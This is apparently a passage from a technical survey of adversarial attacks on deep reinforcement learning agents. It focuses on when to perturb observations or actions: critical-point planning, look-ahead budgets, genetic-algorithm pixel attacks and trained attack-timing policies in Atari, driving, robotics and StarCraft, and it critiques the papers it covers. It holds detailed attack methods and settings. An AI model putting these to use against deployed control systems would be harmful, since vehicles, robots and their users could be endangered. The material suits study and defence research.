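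Sun and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes with different values of Δ and found that the one-step attack did the most harm when Δ was about 0.82. The car usually crashed or went out of control. They don't explain how they made the victim steer at a particular angle, and their account of the C&W method covers only networks that pick an action from a list.

They also checked the predictions by computing the damage score of every candidate angle at every step of one recorded drive, then trying the same attacks in the simulator. The scores identified the critical moments with an accuracy of 81.5%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the attacks led to a crash. If most combinations of step and angle are harmless, a model that always predicted "safe" would also be right most of the time. Accuracy also counts both types of error equally, although a false alarm wastes the attacker's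 only perturbation and a missed opportunity may only mean waiting for the next corner.

### Pong, Breakout and the comparison with a threshold rule

For Pong and Breakout, Sun and colleagues defined T as the distance between the ball and the paddle, multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the victim's side. T is therefore low when the ball is probably moving away from the victim, even if the paddle is far from the ball. Screen images don't directly give the ball's position, so they trained the prediction model on the contents of the console's memory instead. But the victims, trained with A3C, play from images, and they don't explain how the attacker works out a victim's next action from predicted memory.

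They increased N until the attack worked, and found that stopping the paddle from reaching the ball took at least two perturbed steps. A wrong move has an immediate effect in these games, so they also set M to 2. When Δ was too low, the attacker launched attacks that hardly moved the paddle off course, and when it was too high, the attacker rarely found a moment to attack.

| Task | N | M | Values of Δ that worked well | Perturbed steps, Critical Point Attack | Perturbed steps, strategically timed attack |
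|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 2 | 9 to 56 | 2 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 2 | 23 to 43 | 2 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | 3 | about 0.82 | 1 | about 80 |

The Atari counts seem to cover much less than a whole game. Sun and colleagues report that the strategically timed attack needed 6 perturbations in Pong, at an attack rate of 9.0%, and 5 in Breakout, at 4.5%. If the counts and rates describe the same runs, those runs lasted about 67 and 111 steps. Both lengths are closer to a single rally than to the 1,250 steps that Kos and Song's experiment implies for a game of Pong. At two per point, making the victim lose all 21 points of a game would take 42 perturbations.

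In Pong, the planner needed a third as many perturbations as the threshold rule. The improvement is real but smaller than the paper's introduction suggests, because the introduction compares two steps in one rally with the 25% of a whole game that Lin and colleagues reported.

In Pong and Breakout, the damage score and the strategically timed attack's score rose and fell at similar moments. The planner may have saved perturbations by timing them more precisely, or it may have chosen better target actions. The strategically timed attack always aims for the victim's lowest-rated action, whereas the planner looks for the two actions that together do the most harm. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of target choice, but giving the planner's target actions to the threshold rule could.

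TORCS gives better evidence about timing itself. The strategically timed attack needs a finite list of actions, so for this comparison Sun and colleagues trained an A3C victim that chose among seven steering angles. The attack's threshold rule had to perturb about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to match the effect of one perturbation by the planner. On a recorded stretch of road, the threshold rule tended to select steps 65 to 95, where the car was driving straight, while the planner tended to select steps 105 to 135, near a corner, where the car was less stable.

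Sun and colleagues explain that the victim earns more reward on the straights and so has stronger preferences there. Another likely reason is that one of the seven steering angles is obviously right on a straight road, so the policy gives it nearly all the probability, even though the car could recover from a wrong choice. Under either explanation, the threshold rule treated moments when the victim was confident as moments when a wrong action would be dangerous, which they were not.

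### How far the attack is from optimal

Sun and colleagues' method is a threshold rule that uses a much better score, although they describe it as a "global optimal selection of attack strategies". The attacker strikes as soon as a plan scores above Δ, without checking whether a later moment would be better. Sun and colleagues write that the attacker picks the most damaging sequence available at that step, but the algorithm as printed returns the first sequence that passes the threshold.

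In the five-step episode from the previous section, the planner can find the most damaging attack, but whether it waits for it depends on the threshold Δ. Suppose that N is 2 and that the attacker's score measures the lost return exactly. Attacking steps 1 and 2 lowers the victim's return by 7 points, steps 2 and 3 by 13, steps 3 and 4 by 5, and steps 4 and 5 by 8. The planner reaches steps 1 and 2 before the 13-point loss at the bend in the road. If Δ is below 7, it attacks there and the victim loses 7 points. If Δ is between 7 and 13, it waits one step and the victim loses 13. The attacker can't work out the right threshold from within the episode, so it has to practise on other episodes.

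The printed algorithm also doesn't limit the total number of perturbations. N is the length of one plan, and the algorithm doesn't track how many perturbations the attacker has already made. It also can't plan two strikes with a pause between them, because the N steps must be consecutive.

#### Why predicted reward could not replace T

To use the divergence function, the attacker must know what failure looks like in each new task. Predicting the victim's reward instead would remove this requirement, but Sun and colleagues found that their reward predictions became inaccurate as the number of predicted steps grew.

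A short horizon doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may lose reward after the mistake. In the five-step episode, if M is 2 and the attacker counts only the reward lost within those two steps, an attack on steps 2 and 3 appears to remove only 5 points, because the other 8 are lost in steps 4 and 5. The attack therefore seems less effective than one on steps 1 and 2 or on steps 4 and 5. Distance from the road is a better measure here because the car is already in the ditch at step 3, before most of the reward is lost.

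Haroon and colleagues measured how much a short planning horizon weakens a jamming attack. One of their baselines simulates a single jammed tick and jams if the system would move further from balance. On a pendulum, this baseline did about as well as their trained attacker. On a simulated drone with a standard linear controller, it failed to cause a crash in 42% of episodes, while the trained attacker succeeded every time with much less jamming. Near the balance point, a useful jam may show no harm within one tick. A planner that perturbs observations would face the same difficulty.

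A badly chosen T causes its own problems. The damage score is an absolute difference, so it also rises when an attack would make the victim safer. If the car would be at 0.9, close to the edge, without an attack, and some steering angle would bring it back to the centre, the score is 0.9 and the attacker would help the victim. This probably happens rarely with a good driver, which seldom gets so close to the edge. Removing the absolute value would prevent it.

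The attacker could also score the last predicted state with an A3C victim's own critic, which would require no knowledge of the task. The critic's scores might be inaccurate, though, because an attack leads to states that the victim rarely encountered in training. Sun and colleagues don't report trying the critic. They instead avoided the need for a divergence function by training a second attacker, the Antagonist Attack.

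#### The cost of searching

With |A| actions and N steps, the attacker has |A|^N sequences to check. In Pong, which has six actions, two steps give 36 sequences and five steps give 7,776. In TORCS, 200 angles give 40,000 sequences over two steps and 8 million over three. Each sequence takes M predictions, and the attacker has to finish before the victim acts. Sun and colleagues call listing every sequence "a simple way" and allow for other planning methods. The attacker could instead use the sampling method from the enchanting attack, or a tree search that extends only the promising sequences, but neither would be guaranteed to find the best plan.

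An attacker that perturbs only one step also needs access to the victim at other steps. In TORCS, the attacker reads the victim's state and makes 603 predictions at every step until it strikes, and it must be able to tamper at whichever step turns out to be critical. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object to attacks on critical moments because they consider it often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can manipulate the agent at arbitrary times. This objection is weaker for an attacker with permanent access to the victim's software, but such an attacker also has less need to limit itself to one step.

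### Spreading a budget over a future window

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) presents the look-ahead action-space (LAS) attack, in which the attacker also plans over a window of future steps but has a different type of budget. The attacker leaves the victim's observations alone and alters its actions after it has chosen them, for example by changing the thrust of an engine. The budget B limits the total size of these changes over a window of H steps but not their number, so the attacker can make one large change or many small ones.

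At each time step, the attacker replays all the actions so far in a copy of the environment to reach the present state. It then lets the victim continue in the copy until the window ends. For each future step, it computes a change to the action that would lower the action value. If the victim is a policy without action values, the attacker uses the probability of the action instead. When the planned changes exceed the budget B, the attacker shrinks them to fit. It applies only the first change to the real victim, deducts the size of that change from B, shortens the window by one step and plans again. When the window ends, it starts a new one with a full budget.

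The copy is the simulator itself, started with the same random seed, so this attacker avoids the errors of a learned model. However, the procedure is slow and relies on an assumption that few real systems would satisfy. As printed, the algorithm also advances the copy with the victim's *unaltered* actions. The attacker therefore sees where an undisturbed victim would go, but not how one altered action makes the next one more harmful. For example, it could not discover within a single plan that two wrong turns in a row would run the car off the road. It accounts for the effect of earlier changes only when it plans again from the state they produced.

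Lee and colleagues compared the LAS attack with a myopic attack, which may use up to B/H at each step and never looks ahead. They tested the attacks mainly on Lunar Lander, in which the victim fires engines to land a spacecraft. They used budgets of 3, 4 and 5, windows of 5 and 10 steps, and ten episodes for each combination. With a budget of 3 and a window of 5, which gives the myopic attacker 0.6 per step, only the LAS attack lowered the victim's return. With a budget of 5, both attacks lowered it, but the LAS attack lowered it much more. A window of 10 generally weakened the attacks because it spread the same budget over more steps.

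The same pattern appeared in a two-legged walking task, with budgets of 7 to 9, and in three other simulated robots, with budgets of 2 to 4. Looking ahead helped less as the budget grew, because even the myopic attacker could then do nearly all the possible damage. Ten episodes per setting is a small sample, but the result held across several tasks and two training algorithms.

They also tested whether the attacker should concentrate its changes on a few steps, and they did so through the way it shrinks a plan. One method subtracts the same amount from every planned change and drops any that reach zero. With a budget of 2, planned changes of 3, 1 and 1 become 2, 0 and 0. The other scales all the changes down in proportion, to about 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. (In this version the budget limits the square root of the summed squares, so the plan can add up to more than 2.)

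Concentrating the changes generally did less damage than spreading them evenly. In Lunar Lander, the concentrated attack tended to cut the vertical thrusters briefly, and the victim could often fire them again before it went into free fall. The even attack kept interfering, and the lander drifted steadily further from a safe path. Lee and colleagues explained that the harm from changing one action is limited, however large the change, so an attacker who puts too much of the total change into one step gains little and gives the victim time to recover.

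Their attacker was penalized for the size of its changes but could perturb any number of steps, so it had no reason to leave any step alone. The result is therefore weak evidence against attacking at only a few moments. An attacker who may perturb only two steps can't spread its changes evenly over the whole episode, but it can avoid moments from which the victim would recover. The Critical Point Attack is designed to do this when it predicts what happens after the last perturbed step.

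### Comparing now with later

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent planner that addresses the fixed threshold. It attacks teams of agents that fight battles in the video game StarCraft II and, like the LAS attack, overrides their actions directly. In most of the main tests, the attacker may strike once or twice per battle. Each strike lasts four steps, so the timing decision is when to begin.

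The attacker uses a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict how the battle would continue. From the predicted states, it estimates how much a strike would lower the team's action value, added up over the steps of the strike. It makes this estimate for a strike that begins now and for one that begins at each of the next 19 steps. If D₀ is the estimate for the present step and D₁ to D₁₉ are those for the later ones, the attacker strikes now with probability

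exp(D₀/τ) / Σ exp(D_i/τ),

where the sum runs over all 20 estimates. The temperature τ controls how strongly the attacker favours the best moment. If all 20 estimates are equal, it strikes now with a probability of 5%. With τ at 0.5, a present estimate of 3 and later estimates of 1, the probability is 74%. If one of the later steps has the 3 instead, the probability of striking now drops to about 1.4%.

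This attacker waits when it predicts a better moment within the next 19 steps, whereas the Critical Point Attack would strike as soon as a plan passed Δ. It also needs no divergence function, because it scores states with the team's own action values. But it ignores the remaining budget, making the same comparison whether it has one strike left or two, and its predictions don't reach far enough to find a better moment 30 steps away.

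Part of the randomness is deliberate, because the attack is meant to train teams that can withstand it, and a team that was always attacked at the same moments would learn to defend only at those moments. A temperature of 0.5 produced the most robust teams. An attacker who only wanted to do damage would probably do better with a lower temperature.

To test the planner, the experimenters replaced it with random starting times and kept the number of attacks the same. On two StarCraft maps, planned attacks hurt an ordinary team more than randomly timed ones. This is evidence that planning helps, but random timing is a weak baseline, and the test didn't include a threshold rule such as the strategically timed attack.

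Planning at every step takes a lot of computation, so a second Transformer learns to estimate the damage of a strike directly from the states so far. Its training examples come from the full planner's look-ahead. Only the second network runs during a battle, so the attacker no longer has to simulate the future before each decision.

Other recent attacks instead use a model to reduce the access they need. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks robots that work from camera images. It trains a model to simulate the environment because earlier black-box attacks needed too many trials in the real one. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the attacker learns a one-step model from its recordings of the task. It follows gradients through this model to find a perturbation whose predicted next state breaks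 a safety rule, without having to try out candidate actions on the real robot. This model helps the attacker decide *how* to perturb an observation, but looking one step ahead would not be enough to compare moments that are far apart.

A victim may have its own prediction model, as the agents in the ARB4WM benchmark do. But the sparse attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe for these agents simply perturb every n-th frame. An attacker with white-box access could use the agent's model to look ahead, instead of collecting millions of frames to train another.

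## What does the genetic-algorithm attack search for?

The planners in the previous section need a model of the environment, and most also need access to the victim's network. In 2019 Qu and colleagues designed an attack that needs neither. The attacker shows the victim altered screens and uses the victim's action probabilities to improve the alterations. Qu and colleagues called the attack minimalistic because it changes only a few pixels in a few frames.

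The attack uses a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection, to find which pixels to change and by how much. A separate threshold rule, based on entropy, determines which frames to attack.

### What counts as success

Let o be the action that the victim would choose on seeing the true screen s. For a perturbation δ, the attacker computes

D(δ) = max π(s + δ, j) − π(s + δ, o),

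where the maximum is over every action j other than o. D is the probability of the best rival action minus the probability of the original one, and the search tries to make it as large as possible. Suppose a victim in Pong gives "up" a probability of 0.95 and each of the other five actions 0.01. Without a perturbation, D is −0.94. If a perturbation lowers "up" to 0.40 and raises "down" to 0.45, D is 0.05 and the paddle goes down.

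When D is positive, some rival action is more probable than o, so the victim, which takes the most probable action, no longer chooses o. D therefore gives the attacker a better goal than making the new probabilities as different as possible from the old ones. A perturbation might lower "up" from 0.95 to 0.50 and raise the other five actions to 0.10 each. The probabilities have changed a lot, but the victim still goes up. D is −0.40, so the attacker knows to keep searching.

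The guarantee doesn't cover a victim that samples its action from the probabilities. With "up" at 0.40 and "down" at 0.45, such a victim would still go up 40% of the time. The attacker also has to see the probabilities, because if it saw only the chosen action, it couldn't tell a near miss from a useless perturbation.

### How the search works

The attacker describes each altered pixel with three whole numbers: its horizontal position, its vertical position and the change in its grey level. A candidate perturbation of four pixels is a list of 12 numbers. The only limits are that each pixel lies on the 84 by 84 screen and its new grey level is between 0 and 255. One pixel allows about 1.8 million different perturbations, and four pixels allow more than 10²³.

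In the settings that Qu and colleagues used, the search on one frame goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes a population of ten random candidates, queries the victim with each and computes D.
2. It keeps the best two, since the selection rate is 0.2.
3. It makes four new candidates by crossover, which cuts two existing lists at the same point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. One pixel from the first list may thus end up beside a pixel from the second.
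4. It makes four more by mutation, which adds random noise to an existing list. The noise comes from a normal distribution, multiplied by the mutation rate of 0.1.
5. The two survivors and the eight new candidates form the next population, and the attacker repeats the process.

The search stops as soon as D is positive, or after 400 queries. If the attacker queries all ten candidates in every round, that allows 40 rounds.

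The mutation rate is ambiguous as printed. If the noise applied directly to pixel positions, a shift of around 0.1 would nearly always round to zero, so mutation would have almost no effect. *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice* (Hou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used the same attack as a test problem and rescaled all the numbers to between 0 and 1. On that scale, a shift of 0.1 moves a pixel by about eight positions or changes its grey level by about 25, which is a more sensible step.

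The search also does not select for small changes. A black pixel may turn white, so a perturbation can cover a tiny area and still be visible, unlike the FGSM attacks on whole frames. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023) attacks image classifiers with a population-based search that ranks candidates first by how well they fool the network and then by the size of the change. An attacker in a game could do the same, but it would have to keep searching after the first success.

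### Choosing frames by entropy

The attacker looks for frames on which the victim is confident. It measures the victim's uncertainty with the normalised entropy

ζ = −Σ p_i log p_i / log m,

where p_i is the probability of action i and m is the number of actions. Dividing by log m keeps the result between 0, when one action has all the probability, and 1, when all actions are equally likely. The attacker perturbs a frame only if ζ is below a preset threshold.

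The confident victim described above, with one action at 0.95 and five at 0.01, has an entropy of about 0.16. A victim with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 has an entropy of about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.2, the attacker would attack only the first. In Pong, Qu and colleagues found that entropy was low when the ball was close to the paddle and high when it was far away.

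This rule resembles the strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues, since both measure how strongly the victim prefers its chosen action. Their attack would score the same two victims at 0.94 and 0.15. Duplicate actions distort both measures. For example, if a victim splits its probability evenly between two versions of "up", the entropy is about 0.39 instead of 0.

The entropy-based timing rule also makes the pixel search harder, because it selects frames on which the victim is confident. D starts near −1 on these frames, so the attacker has to change the victim's action probabilities a lot, whereas D starts at 0 when the victim is undecided and almost any disturbance is enough. The genetic algorithm therefore runs on the frames where it is most likely to run out of queries, in the hope that a success there will harm the victim more.

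### One pixel and six frames

Qu and colleagues tested trained victims on six Atari games: Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. Each victim had 40 million steps of training with DQN, PPO, A2C or ACKTR. The last three algorithms train networks that output action probabilities directly. All the networks had the same structure, and the researchers repeated each attack 30 times.

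In the first experiment, the attack changed between one and ten pixels in every frame whose entropy was below the average. In Breakout, changing a single pixel, or about 0.01% of the frame, cut the score of all four victims by more than half. In Qbert, two pixels reduced the DQN victim's score from 10,000 to 0. Four pixels were enough to ruin most victims' scores in most games. But a threshold at the average entropy can select a large share of the frames, so these results don't show how few frames an attacker needs to perturb.

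Next they fixed the number of pixels at four and varied the threshold. In Breakout, any threshold above 0.3 reduced the scores of the PPO, A2C and ACKTR victims to 0. Thresholds below 0.2 selected fewer than 50 frames in Breakout and fewer than 100 in BeamRider.

Under both restrictions, the attacker changed one pixel per frame in an average of six frames per game, and the DQN victim's score in Breakout fell from 224 to 13.7. The games averaged about 535 frames, so the attack rate was about 1%. With the same threshold, the attacker perturbed 27 frames against the PPO victim, whose score also fell sharply.

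The count of six perturbed frames is more informative than the 1% attack rate, because each successful attack in Breakout makes the victim lose one of its five lives, which shortens the game and makes the rate look higher. If the six frames are the total for a whole game, the attacker used little more than one perturbation per life. Sun and colleagues found that their planner needed two consecutive wrong moves to make an A3C victim miss the ball. The two findings may be compatible, since the victims differ and the DQN victim probably lost some lives without being attacked.

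These experiments don't show how much of the damage is due to the entropy rule. Raising the threshold changes which frames the attacker perturbs, but it also increases their number. Comparing the frames the rule selects with the same number of frames picked at random would isolate the effect of timing, but Qu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### A changed action may cost nothing

The attacker wants a low return, but the attack searches for a perturbation that changes the victim's action. To justify this, Qu and colleagues use a principle of Bellman's to argue that if the victim's original action was the best one, departing from it leads to a worse outcome. This holds only if the original action was strictly better than the replacement. In Pong, two different actions move the paddle up, and swapping one for the other makes D positive and ends the search without changing how the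 paddle moves. Even a real change of direction doesn't lower the return if the victim has time to correct it.

The attacker could avoid the first problem by choosing a target action and maximising its probability minus the highest probability among the other actions. This is the Carlini–Wagner objective with its sign reversed, and a genetic algorithm can use it without gradients. The search would probably need more queries, because it could no longer stop as soon as any other action became more probable than the original one.

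A more thorough remedy is to search directly for actions that cause harm. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for teams of agents, after observing that a poor action by one agent doesn't necessarily make the team fail. They used differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm that makes each new candidate by adding half the difference between two existing candidates to a third. Each candidate lists which agents to attack and which actions they should take. A separately trained network estimates the whole team's expected return under each candidate, and the search ranks candidates by that estimate, so changing an action without harming the team doesn't improve a candidate's rank. The attacker then uses FGSM to craft perturbations that target the chosen actions. The search runs again at every time step, so this attacker doesn't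 decide when to attack either.

Like the strategically timed attack, the entropy rule measures the victim's confidence rather than the harm a mistake would do. Both also score each frame separately, so they miss wrong moves that do harm only in combination. Krish and Rahmati report cases in simulated robotics where attacks on scattered key moments did too little damage, while attacks packed into a short window worked as well as successful scattered attacks.

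#### Entropy on a DQN's scale

For DQN victims, Qu and colleagues also used the softmax conversion, which makes the entropy depend on the scale of the rewards. If one action is worth 1 and the other five are worth 0, the entropy is about 0.94, and the victim looks undecided. If the game awarded ten times as many points, the values would be 10 and 0, and the entropy would be about 0.001. The victim would choose the same action in both cases, and a mistake would be just as serious relative to the total score.

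This probably explains why, in the threshold experiment, the DQN victims' scores in Pong and Seaquest held fairly steady until the threshold rose close to 1. Qu and colleagues attribute the steady scores to greater variance in the converted probabilities, which left fewer frames below any given threshold. When the action values are close together, softmax makes the agent look undecided in almost every frame, so the attacker rarely attacks. The steady scores are therefore not evidence that DQN victims are harder to fool.

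The conversion may even have helped the attacker in Breakout. A DQN's action values estimate future return, so its low entropy is a better indication than a PPO victim's of how much the choice of action affects that return. This would be consistent with the attacker needing only six frames against the DQN, but one game is not enough to establish it.

### Reusing the last perturbation

An attacker has little time to make 400 queries. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so a victim that chooses an action every four frames does so every 67 milliseconds. To make 400 queries in that time, the attacker would have to run the victim's network about 6,000 times per second. It would also need a copy of the victim, or some way to query it between actions, because a victim that received the trial screens during play would act on them. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial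 Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also consider many other attacks too slow to fool a victim in real time.

Qu and colleagues therefore tried a warm start, in which the first population includes the best perturbation from the previous attacked frame rather than only random candidates. They compared this with a random start on four randomly chosen frames in each of the six games, running ten searches per frame with each method. The warm start was generally much faster. On many frames, the random start took far longer to make D positive or never did. In some cases the old perturbation worked unchanged on the new frame, so the attacker needed no search.

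This is likely to work because consecutive inputs share three of their four stacked frames. Kos and Song had already found that an attacker could reuse one perturbation for ten frames of Pong. The policy may also be sensitive to similar changes from one input to the next, since Korkmaz found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* that the directions in which a policy is most sensitive are correlated even across different environments.

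Warm starts suit frequent attacks better than rare ones. An attacker that perturbs six frames in 535 waits about 90 frames between attacks on average, and by then the ball and paddle may be somewhere else. The attacker could keep a recent perturbation ready by searching on the frames in between without showing the results to the victim, but it would then be computing almost continuously to attack six frames.

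The same group's follow-up, *Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), compares three ways to reuse earlier perturbations. The simplest takes the perturbation from an earlier frame, while the other two use random projections and principal components, which compress images so that a program can compare them with little computation. The three methods differ in effectiveness and in how much computation they need. On the same number of victims and games as before, reuse often cut the time needed to generate an attack to nearly zero.

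Hou and colleagues tested reuse on a larger scale. Their attacker had solutions for 1,000 earlier frames and had to find a four-pixel perturbation for a new one, against ACKTR victims in BeamRider, Qbert and Seaquest. The experimenters made 24%, 14% or 4% of the earlier frames closely related to the new one, and the search generally took more rounds as this share fell. The two methods that needed the fewest rounds to change the victim's action build a statistical model of the good solutions for each earlier frame and adjust how much they rely on each model as the search proceeds. They took longer to complete 1,000 queries than a plain genetic algorithm or a simple warm start, so the best choice depends on whether the attacker is short of queries or time. In all these tests the experimenters supplied the frame to attack.

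### Searching for the moments themselves

A genetic algorithm could search for a schedule. Each candidate would be a list of time steps, perhaps with a target action for each, and the attacker would rank candidates by the victim's return in a simulated episode. No attack published up to the end of 2026 seems to do this against a single agent.

One obstacle to searching for a schedule is the number of steps required. Evaluating a perturbation takes one query, but evaluating a schedule takes a whole episode, so 400 evaluations with 535-step episodes would take 214,000 steps. The attacker would also need to replay episodes exactly, since a fixed list of steps to perturb is of little use if the ball comes from a different direction next time.

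Attacks that work in combination are also harder to find. In the five-step episode from earlier, attacking steps 1 and 4 makes the victim lose 10 points, and attacking steps 2 and 3 makes it lose 13. An algorithm that starts from steps 1 and 4 and replaces one step at a time can't reach steps 2 and 3 through improvements alone, because no single replacement makes the victim lose more than 10 points. The algorithm would have to replace both steps at once or include the better pair in its first population. That is easy with ten possible pairs, but much harder with the 79,800 pairs in a 400-step episode.

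#### An evolved attacker

Evolving a policy that decides when to attack is more practical. In *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) used an evolution strategy to search for the policy's parameters. It keeps a probability distribution over these parameters, draws several sets, runs episodes with each and shifts the distribution towards the sets that score best. The attacker learns from the victim's inputs, outputs and rewards, without access to its network.

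They tested it in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, collecting yellow bananas while avoiding blue ones, and driving a toy car. When the attacker struck, it blanked out the victim's observation, blurred the sensor readings or added an FGSM perturbation. The returns below are averaged over ten tests of each kind of noise. The threshold rule comes from Lin and colleagues, with β set to 0.3.

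| Task and victim | No attack | Random timing | Threshold rule | Evolved attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Robot arm, A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Bananas, DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Bananas, A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Car, DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Car, A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The evolved attacker did more damage than random timing in every row and about as much as the threshold rule. That is a respectable result because the evolved attacker doesn't use the victim's action probabilities or values, which the threshold rule needs. Another threshold rule in the same paper did more damage than both in all six rows. It also uses the victim's outputs, but it updates a weight for each action during the episode.

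But the lead over random timing is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues capped the random attacker at 40 attacks per episode but don't report how many the other attackers made, so the evolved attacker may just have attacked more often. The FGSM perturbations also used the gradients of a trained DQN, so only the timing was black-box in those tests.

The attacker's reward may also have limited the attack. The paper defines this reward as minus the absolute value of the victim's reward. If this applies at each step, the attacker loses a point whenever the victim collects a banana of either colour. It would then learn to keep the victim away from all bananas, even though steering the victim towards the blue ones would lower the victim's return further.

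#### Evolution and search in later work

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also combines evolution with timing, in attacks that override the actions of agents in a team. Each attacker uses reinforcement learning to learn whom to attack and when, given a fixed number of attacks. The evolutionary part keeps an archive of attackers that are both damaging and different from one another. The goal is to train a team against varied opponents, so a single best schedule would be of little use.

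More recent black-box attacks mostly use trained networks instead of evolutionary search. In SEBA, Huang and colleagues train one network to estimate the victim's future return from its inputs and outputs, and another to generate perturbations that lower that return. The first network gives the attacker a measure of harm that the minimalistic attack lacks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Transformer to generate perturbations that are related from one time step to the next. Both methods deal more with what perturbations to apply than with choosing a few moments to apply them.

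*Optimized Adversarial Tactics for Disrupting Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the closest recent method to a search over schedules. The attacker overrides a team's actions for a single block of consecutive steps. It uses a prediction model to simulate the whole episode once for every possible starting step, then picks the start that most changes the predicted outcome. This needs no threshold, and it compares early and late starts before committing to one. Trying every option is practical because the block's length is fixed, so the attacker only has to choose where it starts. An episode of 100 steps has at most 100 possible starts, and simulating them all takes about 10,000 one-step predictions, so a genetic algorithm would offer no advantage.

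## How can an attacker be trained to decide when to perturb?

Simulating every option in advance is practical when the attacker only has to choose when one block of attacks begins, but there are too many possible schedules when it can attack at scattered moments. The attacker can instead train a network that takes each state as input and outputs whether to attack or wait, and use an existing method such as FGSM or PGD to compute the perturbation. The network then needs only two outputs, regardless of how many pixels the screen has or how many actions the victim can take.

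### Why a good moment can look worthless

In *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents*, Yu, Chen and Lin (2023) constructed a three-step game in which threshold rules fail even against a perfect victim. The victim turns left or right three times and receives a reward only at the end. It can still finish with a reward of 1 after either first turn, so both have the same action value, and it goes left. The worst reward on the left branch is −1, but a wrong last turn on the right branch gives −10.

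An attacker with two perturbations should use them on the first and last steps. The first sends the victim into the right-hand branch, where it heads for the reward of 1 by itself, and the second turns it towards the −10 instead. The first perturbation does no damage on its own. The victim's two action values are equal at that step, so a rule that ranks steps by the gap between them ranks it last. The value rule of Kos and Song and the strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues both perturb the second and third steps instead, and the victim finishes with −1.

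Looking at the first step alone doesn't show that it is a good time to attack, because the damage comes later. Reinforcement learning handles this by passing the values of later states back to earlier ones. Suppose the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's reward, minus 1 for each perturbation. At the last step of the right-hand branch, attacking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and waiting is worth −1. One step earlier, the attacker should wait, so that state is also worth 9. At the first step, attacking leads to the right-hand branch and is worth 9 − 1 = 8, while waiting leads to the left-hand branch, where the attacker can get at most 0.

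A DQN attacker learns these numbers by playing the game many times. After each step, it moves its estimate for the chosen action towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the next state, so the damage at the end gradually raises the estimates for earlier steps. When Yu and colleagues trained such an attacker on their game, it found the right two moments to perturb with a penalty of 1 or 0.1 per perturbation. With a penalty of 10 it never attacked, which was also correct, because two perturbations would have added 20 in penalties and lowered the victim's reward by only 11.

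### An attacker with two actions

In the general method, the attacker observes the victim's true state at each time step and outputs 1 to attack or 0 to wait. If it attacks, a separate program crafts the perturbation. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, minus a penalty λ if it attacked. In Pong with λ = 0.1, for example, the attacker receives 0.9 for a step on which it perturbs the screen and the victim loses a point. The method makes no assumptions about the game or the victim's training algorithm, but the attacker has to play many episodes against the victim and see the rewards.

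Yu and colleagues replaced a hard budget with the penalty, arguing that every budget corresponds to some penalty and vice versa. Their proof uses the average number of perturbations in place of the maximum. With a hard limit, the claim fails in their three-step game because, as in the five-step episode, no penalty makes a single attack the best choice.

The trained attackers therefore have a typical attack rate but no fixed limit. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to calculate which λ gives a particular budget. As a starting point, they suggest dividing the return the victim could lose by the number of steps in an episode. With that λ, the total penalty for perturbing every step equals the most the attacker could gain, so it has to be selective to gain more than it loses in penalties. The formula gives about 0.016 for Pong and 7.3 for the shooting game Riverraid, where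 scores run into the thousands. In the longest training runs, they used 0.1 and 10, respectively.

### What training achieved in Atari games

The victims were ready-made DQN agents. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the victim's previous action instead of using the new one, so no two episodes were alike and a fixed list of moments to attack would have been little use. The attacker used untargeted FGSM with ε = 0.01 and could change only the newest of the four stacked frames.

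Yu and colleagues trained one attacker per game for 200 million frames, the same number used to train the victims. They then set the threshold rules and a random attacker to the same attack rate and used the same perturbations for all of them. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of timing, unlike the experiments of Sun and colleagues and of Qu and colleagues. The table gives the victim's return, averaged over ten episodes.

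| Game | No attack | Attack rate | Trained attacker | Random timing | Value rule | Strategically timed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 18.4 | 3.9% | −21.0 | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1,063 | 10.3% | 104 | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 |
| Seaquest | 1,280 | 13.5% | 362 | 978 | 662 | 746 |
| Riverraid | 12,912 | 17.9% | 446 | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 |

The trained attacker did the most damage in all four games, and in Pong the victim lost every point. Ten episodes is a small sample and the scores vary a lot, but the differences in Pong and Riverraid are too large to be chance. These results are stronger evidence for learned timing than those of Yang and colleagues, whose evolved attacker only did as well as the strategically timed attack, in tests that didn't equalize the attack rates.

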